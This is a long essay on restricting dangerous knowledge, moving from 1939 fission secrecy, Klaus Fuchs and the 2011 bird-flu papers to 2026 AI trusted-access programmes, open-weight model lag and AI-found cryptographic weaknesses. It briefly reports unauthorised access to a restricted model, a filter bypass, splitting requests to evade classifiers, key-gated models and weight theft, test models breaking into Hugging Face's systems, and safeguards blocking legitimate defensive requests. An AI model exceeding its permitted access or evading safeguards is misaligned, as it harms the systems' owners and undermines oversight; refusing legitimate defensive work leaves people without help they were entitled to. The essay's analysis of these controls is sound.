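The physicists who studied nuclear fission just before the Second World War tried to restrict who saw their results, without a government order. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces the idea to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In 1935, before anybody had discovered fission, Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his ideas were unworkable and because secrecy went against their idea of science.

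News of fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939. Physicists did not yet know whether it could cause a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits makes others split. When Szilard proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a chain reaction as unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

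By March, experiments at Columbia had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, but Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them back. On 31 March one of Szilard's allies cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, they would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

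The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. But Joliot refused, and Weart lists several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and feared that others would publish first, in which case his group might lose the money to develop nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. The French had also read a mistaken news report that the Washington group had announced the same discovery, and they doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

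Joliot's group published on 22 April. Three physicists in Germany soon wrote to the authorities about the discovery, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German scholars met to set up a committee on uranium research only a week after the paper appeared. Weart also credits the French paper with starting official research in Britain, which makes Rotblat's decision to talk look less important than it does in Bostrom and colleagues' account.

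Joliot's group had made its own measurements within weeks of the similar ones at Columbia. No trusted reader had leaked anything, and even perfect discretion at Columbia could not have kept the knowledge secret. Keeping the secret required every capable laboratory to agree. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which one member of a group can spoil something that requires everyone's cooperation.

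In 1940 Szilard tried again. He first asked the *Physical Review* to hold back one of his own papers, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis. An administrator at Columbia asked Fermi to keep an important measurement secret, and Fermi reluctantly did. Szilard also proposed paying extra to physicists who were not yet established, because withholding papers could hurt them.

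In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that pointed to a second route to a bomb, though Turner had not realised it. Szilard persuaded him to delay it. But on 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same route, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Even a trustworthy reader cannot deliberately protect a secret without recognising it as one.

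Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a voluntary system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee. The committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publications on fission. By then France was falling to Germany, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

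It is hard to say how much this delayed anyone. Weart argues that Fermi's unpublished measurement might have changed the war, because German physicists got the same measurement wrong and gave up on a practical reactor design. Plokhy says instead that Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project, lacked a pure enough supply of the material this design required. Turner's paper is a clearer case. Weart thinks it could have given the Germans an essential clue, but Plokhy reports that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a member of Heisenberg's group, had the same basic idea in 1940. Withholding the paper may still have denied the Germans some details and some confidence.

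### What the silence revealed

Breit's committee kept American findings out of the journals, but readers could see that the papers had stopped. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had discovered a form of fission himself, looked for new work on the subject in 1942. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart the Soviet Union's own.

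The silence was easy to notice. TIME had reported that American scientists were voluntarily censoring their publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that was not secret. As an expert, Flyorov also knew which physicists had been working on fission and how exciting the field had been, so he could tell that they had not simply lost interest.

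Flerov's inference probably did not start the Soviet project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter. A review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995) says Soviet intelligence had also obtained, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross, a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, Soviet scientists and intelligence reports together prompted Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

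The Soviets already knew that uranium was important before they noticed the silence. According to Plokhy, George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, clipped a front-page article on uranium from the *New York Times* in May 1940 and mailed it to his father, a prominent Soviet scientist. After letters from his father and a colleague, the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a commission on uranium by the end of July. In October two young physicists in Kharkiv proposed a bomb, but Soviet experts rejected the idea. The article drew attention to the possible use of uranium, and the silence two years later was evidence that other countries were taking it seriously.

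Breit's committee might have revealed less if it had let the number of papers fall gradually, or had encouraged physicists to keep publishing harmless work on fission. But many of the physicists were busy with secret research, and an expert might still have noticed that the papers had become dull. Similarly, a filter that refuses only dangerous questions reveals which questions are dangerous.

### A spy and an official report

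During the war, the American government replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangements with the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at the Los Alamos laboratory, was one of the project's trusted readers and a Soviet spy. According to The New York Review of Books' summary of Holloway's history, Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that in September he told a courier how much bomb material the United States was producing.

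Fuchs intended to pass on what he learned, so the secret was lost once the project admitted him. A model in which every reader has the same small chance of leaking each year does not fit his case. Suppose instead that each person who passes vetting has a 1% chance of being a spy. A group of ten then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one spy, and a group of a hundred has about a 63% chance. These odds depend on whom the project admits rather than on time, so a secret that appears to have lasted ten years may have reached the enemy in the first week.

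The owners of a secret may not learn that it has leaked for years. Fuchs confessed to the British authorities in January 1950, more than four years after he described the bomb to the Soviets. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Fuchs had also given them an idea that later proved important to the hydrogen bomb, although he told the FBI that he had not. Likewise, if an AI developer sees no sign of a leak from its vetted users, that is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

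Soviet intelligence relied on more than one man. In October 1944, Boris Merkulov told Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, that his own service was still trying to get more details of uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). So the leak rate depends on how badly outsiders want a secret as well as on how trustworthy its readers are.

Stolen knowledge still took time to use. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, could not show the early British reports to his colleagues, and Beria worried that the reports were disinformation. Fuchs's description might also have been wrong, so Soviet scientists checked everything for themselves. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The New York Review of Books notes that the Manhattan Project had taken about as long, but that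 the Soviets were working in a country devastated by war. According to Holloway, people in Russia were still arguing bitterly in the 1990s over how much credit belonged to the spies and how much to the scientists.

Some of the stolen information was misleading. Fuchs reported early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out not to work. These ideas helped prompt Soviet interest in the weapon, but Soviet scientists spent years, until early 1954, trying to make a design based on them succeed. The scientists built their first hydrogen bomb from a different idea of their own. If an oracle gave only correct answers, its owners would not have the accidental protection of errors that slow down whoever steals them.

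The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that an atomic bomb could work. Within days the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project meant partly to let scientists know what they could discuss in public. Soviet scientists used the report alongside their secret sources when choosing between methods. Governments that keep data secret may still have good reasons to release some of it, especially once the main idea is public.

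Outsiders who had made no promise of secrecy could go further than the report did. In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars to work out how the bomb functioned. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that they opposed scientific secrecy and intended to publish their conclusions, but the War Department disagreed. They started from the published account and, in the magazine's words, "extrapolated into dangerous territory". Their work suggests that *r* had risen sharply since 1939, because a physicist in 1945 knew that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like.

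Many Manhattan Project scientists drew the same conclusion. Those who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". According to the CERN Courier, Szilard was among the scientists who warned officials that they could not keep the underlying ideas secret. In 1939 he had hoped secrecy would delay German physicists who did not yet know whether a bomb was possible. By the end of the war any competent government could find that out for itself, so his change of heart was smaller than it seems.

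In a 1946 statement quoted by APS News (2024), the army proposed to release useful research withheld during the war, but only where this would not endanger national security. The statement didn't list particular findings, so officials still had to decide case by case which details remained dangerous.

### Bird flu: details for vetted scientists only

Scientific journals later tried to make such decisions themselves. Some people thought two studies in the early 2000s might help makers of biological weapons. Afterward, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a convention that could reduce the unilateralist's curse, because authors and editors would no longer decide alone.

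The system's hardest test came in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people, and the experiments suggested that it might become able to. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

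The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers. In December 2011 the government announced the board's recommendation that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not censor the papers. The journals were willing to consider its request, but they wanted a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details. The government said it was working on one.

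The plan combined output filtering for the public with audience restriction for specialists. It could still protect the data, but newspapers around the world had already reported that such a virus was possible. The dispute also drew attention to the work, as any public argument about a dangerous paper is likely to.

Nobody found a workable way to choose which specialists should receive the details. Health laboratories that monitored flu in birds and people had a strong claim to them, because the details might help them recognise a dangerous virus in nature. Many of those laboratories were outside the United States, in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, make them keep the secret and satisfy the laws of several countries. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that this could not be done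 quickly enough, and favoured eventual publication in full.

Under the survival model, if 100 laboratories had each given five people the details, and each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them each year, the secret would have had about a 61% chance of lasting a year and less than a 1% chance of lasting ten. These numbers are again illustrative. Sharing with only ten people would have been much safer but would have left out most of the laboratories the plan was supposed to help.

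Another group might also have rediscovered the results independently. Two groups using different methods had already produced similar results within months of each other. In January 2012, virologists agreed to temporarily halt this kind of research, which presumably reduced the risk for a while. But the halt was voluntary, and people already knew that the experiments had worked.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the two papers. In his revision, Fouchier explained more clearly that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, which made the virus seem less alarming than early reports had suggested. The government had also just adopted a policy for overseeing such research. The board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's.

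The board reversed its position because it had new information about the danger and the benefits, and because no system existed for sharing the details only with vetted scientists. The government never gave those scientists the details, so the reversal is not evidence that they would have leaked them. Even after the reversal, the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, about six months after the request to withhold the details.

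## How do AI developers limit dangerous answers to vetted people today?

The 2012 plan to give vetted scientists the missing bird flu details failed partly because nobody had a system for doing it. Several AI developers now use such systems to decide who may ask a model dangerous questions, and in 2025 the journal *Science* accepted one for controlling who may read the finished data behind a study.

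Someone guarding finished data can read it and choose readers according to how dangerous it is, but a developer who lets people question an AI is approving them for answers that nobody has seen yet. The survival model assumed that every reader knew the same secret. If 5,000 people question the same AI, most will hold different answers, so one careless user exposes only a small part of what the AI has revealed. But one malicious user can ask for anything the AI can work out, so misuse matters more, relative to leaks, than it does with finished data.

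### How a trusted access programme works

A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes one that has had three levels since October 2026. All applicants describe the security work they want to do. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and must confirm that they protect their own accounts, for example by requiring more than a password to log in.

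| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-ins to test defences, writing attack tools | Authorised break-ins to critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
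| Further evidence | None beyond the identity check and description | For example, staff certifications or a professional accreditation | Authority to test such systems, in a review involving the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic normally stores approved users' questions and answers to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Some filtering remains at every level of access. Nobody may use the models for extortion or mass destruction of data, and approval for security work does not loosen the filters on biology.

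Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission, usually for what Anthropic calls a managed service. Only the firm's staff prompt the model, and clients receive finished work that the staff have reviewed, not the raw output. The firm therefore limits what its clients may read, in addition to Anthropic's limits on who may prompt the model.

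Identity checks can confirm who someone is and that they work in security, but they reveal little about what that person will do with an answer. A dishonest employee of a respected firm would pass. But someone who has given their name and knows that Anthropic stores their questions has more to lose by misusing an answer than an anonymous chatbot user does. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks will not prevent all misuse.

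OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both levels involve identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. From September, individual users also needed a physical security key.

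Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model can still refuse. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the public safeguards and only 2.0% with Blue access. OpenAI had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% and is available through Daybreak Red. A thief who took over a Blue account would still face the model's own refusals on such requests, whereas the main obstacle to misusing a Red account would be OpenAI's monitoring.

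### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

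The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, the partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. They agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

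Anthropic restricted access to the whole Mythos Preview model, so it did not have to recognise which answers were dangerous. If the model had produced an alarming discovery in metallurgy, only people with access would have seen it. But everyone else was also unable to use the model for harmless work.

The restriction seems to have failed on its first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access and had used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks.

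Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have broken in. That is a guess, but Anthropic would find it hard to rule out, just as the Manhattan Project could not tell that Fuchs was a spy.

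The intruders reportedly did not get in through a partner's staff. Contractors and engineers can also let an outsider in, so a developer who counts only approved users underestimates how many people could do so. Unlike the owner of a stolen blueprint, Anthropic could shut the intruders out once it identified their route, although they would keep any answers they had saved.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's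 cybersecurity agency, also received access. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, about 4 per million people per year, a group of 200,000 would have about a 55% chance of at least one leak each year. At the rate he estimated for the FBI, it would have about 49 leaks a year on average.

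### One model for two audiences

Anthropic later gave its public and restricted models different names. The Fable models go to the public with filters on dangerous subjects, and the Mythos models go to vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public now gets the harmless answers that Anthropic withheld in April, but Anthropic again depends on filters to identify the answers it reserves for vetted users.

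On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed a much blunter restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It believed the government was reacting to the bypass of Fable 5's filters, which Anthropic considered minor.

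The order also cut off users whom Anthropic had already vetted. The National Security Agency lost its access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About two weeks later, the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 unavailable. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the remaining controls ended on 30 June and that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

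Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse an answer. The order excluded a Dutch engineer who protects a power grid but would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. The sequence in which access returned suggests that officials later found a hundred known organisations easier to accept than a filtered model open to anyone, even though those organisations got the version with fewer safeguards.

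### Astra's unnamed testers

In September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to initially limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

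*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI described them as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure but declined to name them. It planned to watch how the model performed with these testers, and then widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without making misuse too easy.

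Keeping the testers' names secret may protect them from spies who would attack their accounts, but outsiders then cannot judge whether OpenAI chose well. Glasswing's named partners were easier both to assess and to target.

OpenAI became more cautious that week, while Anthropic announced new versions of Fable and Mythos that interrupt users less often, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Customers had complained about refusals, and both companies were preparing to go public. A developer that earns money from its users has a reason to give more people access, regardless of the effect on secrecy.

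### Vetted access in biology

Developers have similar programmes for biologists, but these are mainly for institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Organisations use OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to describe what they want to do with its general models. They must apply separately if they need GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biological model. Researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

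An institution's controls matter in biology because someone who gets a dangerous answer may need a laboratory to use it. A university can check who enters its laboratory and which organisms they handle. These checks provide some protection if the model's developer misjudges a user, but not if the user takes the answer to another laboratory.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar arrangements for specialised tools. It would set access rules based on a tool's risk, and it offers criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and ways to verify them. It also points out that managed access lets developers oversee how people use a tool. Developers can't oversee someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer.

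### Releasing a finished study in tiers

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. AI design tools can change a protein's building blocks, called amino acids, in ways meant to preserve what the protein does. A toxin redesigned this way may no longer resemble any sequence the software checks for.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening systems with more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, which they created using open-source AI, as heise online's *Study* describes. Thousands of the variants got through. The researchers then helped improve the software, and *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports a 97% detection rate after the changes.

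The team faced the same problem as the bird flu researchers. Other scientists needed enough detail to check the work, but that detail could help someone smuggle an order past a screening company. *Science* rejected the first submission because nobody could reproduce the study from its description, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the researchers, was not surprised, since one aim was to keep bad actors from copying the designs.

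They published the paper but entrusted the sensitive data and software to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. IBBIS evaluates each person who requests the material and decides what level of access to give them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says an endowment will pay for storage and distribution permanently, and that *Science* was, as far as Microsoft knew, the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

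By the time their paper came out, Wittmann and colleagues, unlike the bird flu researchers, had an organisation ready to decide who qualified for access. The paper was also useful to readers who did not qualify, because its main lesson for screening companies was to update their software.

IBBIS restricts access only to the details. Anyone who reads the paper learns that AI can disguise dangerous proteins from screening software, which is an idea hazard, and anyone can get open-source design tools and try to produce new variants. Withholding the original variants therefore hinders an attacker less than withholding a unique blueprint would. The repaired screening software protects against rediscovered variants as well as leaked ones, though not perfectly. If each of ten variants had an independent 3% chance of escaping detection, at least one would get through about 26% of the time, but a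 variant that escaped might not work as a toxin.

An attacker might also order a sequence in pieces, much as someone might ask a chatbot for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations. The same team tested this in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four repaired systems could reliably detect fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

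### Putting both controls in one system

Several researchers have proposed classifying the question first and checking the person only if the subject is sensitive. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Wybitul suggests refusing sensitive requests by default and letting users unlock particular categories of knowledge. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, anyone could get basic information. Users would need to prove their identity to get answers about protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and would need a biosafety certificate for answers about viral surface proteins. A vetted plant scientist would not automatically get answers about virology.

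*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a similar proposal for cybersecurity. Most users would get a model that blocks requests for working attacks, while authorised security researchers and academics could ask for them. The scheme needs one program that classifies requests accurately and resists jailbreaks, and another that identifies and monitors trusted users. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built similar programmes.

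These designs reduce wrongful refusals because a researcher can prove who they are instead of hoping that their question sounds innocent. But the system checks identity only after its classifier recognises a request as sensitive, so for dangers that no list contains, the combined system is no better than the classifier alone. If 100 attackers ask dangerous questions, the classifier recognises 90 of them, and vetting stops 99% of the attackers it examines, about 11 succeed. Ten of those were never vetted, so even perfect vetting would not stop them.

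Other researchers propose building the access control into the model itself. SudoLM, a method published in 2024, trains a model to use a protected part of its knowledge only when the prompt includes a secret key. Authorised users have the key and everyone else gets a refusal, so the developer can serve both groups with one model. But the key doesn't prove who is using it, and a trusted user can share it as easily as a password. The protected knowledge also remains in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who stole the weights could try to retrain the model to answer without a key.

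### How much time a restriction buys

Limiting dangerous answers to vetted people depends on outsiders having no other model that can answer the same questions. The main threat to this is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot vet the users of a downloaded copy or make them keep its filters.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an estimate from October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The research group compares models using an index called the Cyber ECI. It took the top-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and measured how long before its release the best closed models had first reached the same score.

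Other estimates are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2 as similar in cybersecurity ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

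By Epoch's estimate, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, the restriction would lose much of its value between early October and early November 2026. Those dates are only a rough guide. Rivals may take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview because it was a large advance on Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Weaker models may also find some flaws much sooner.

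The length of the lag depends partly on what a few developers choose to do. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Each such delay keeps Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions useful for longer. But a single developer can make those restrictions useless by releasing a capable model, just as Joliot, by publishing, ended other physicists' effort to keep fission research out of the journals.

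Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting the best models has become pointless. An attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, gives the argument some support. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open Chinese model that an attacker could also have downloaded.

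Still, a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. If a flaw takes nine months to repair and attackers with open models can find it after six and a half, they have two and a half months to exploit it. Attackers could have had all nine months if the public had had access to the restricted model from the start. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since warned that organisations have only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

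The same delay would help less against a biological weapon. Once everyone has installed a software fix, knowing about the old flaw is no longer much use to an attacker. Better screening can make a dangerous protein harder to order, and vaccines or antitoxins protect people against some toxins. But developing a new vaccine or antitoxin and getting it to everyone at risk usually takes much longer than writing and installing a software fix.

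## Can trusted readers act on a secret answer without revealing it?

Defenders who use a head start to fix a weakness may show outsiders where it is. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used models unavailable to the public to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and shows who sent them. One weakness was in a scheme that nobody used yet, so the few people who knew could wait quietly until Anthropic published it. Others were in systems that protect the internet, and the people who knew had to start replacing those systems in public.

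### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they were large enough. It was a candidate for a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. The researcher did not specialise in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

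HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored their strength, but it would also have made HAWK much less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to use it.

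Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. It published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Before publication, the people who knew about the attack had nothing to repair because no bank or website depended on HAWK, so they did little that outsiders could notice.

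Keeping the attack secret for longer would probably have achieved little. PostQuantum.com's *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that Anthropic's attack used tools specialists already had, only more thoroughly, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Anyone with a capable model could have tried the same tools.

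Readers need to know whether a secret answer is right before they act on it. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but nobody can run that attack because it would take far too long. Mythos Preview developed it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Outside experts might have been faster, but consulting them would have meant sharing the answer with more people.

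Anthropic ended its report by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people already relied on.

### The lattice papers and the rumours

On 16 November Anthropic privately shared another set of findings with several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. The main finding was a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the lattice problems behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, faster than any known method, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic published the work on 30 November and said the results have no practical consequences for today's systems, as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Independent reviewers agreed, estimating that breaking current encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long,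 according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

Speculation spread in the two weeks between sharing and publication. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* begins its timeline on 25 November, when the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly keeping cryptographic "bombshells" secret. The journal *Nature* published a speculative story the next day. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose broken cryptography. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and some people guessed that Anthropic was about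 to announce a major discovery. Weis replied that the group was independent and that he had not been hinting at anything.

Bostrom warned that clumsy secrecy draws attention. In November, an attempt to prepare for disclosure also drew attention. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, complains that people took the coordination itself as evidence of catastrophe.

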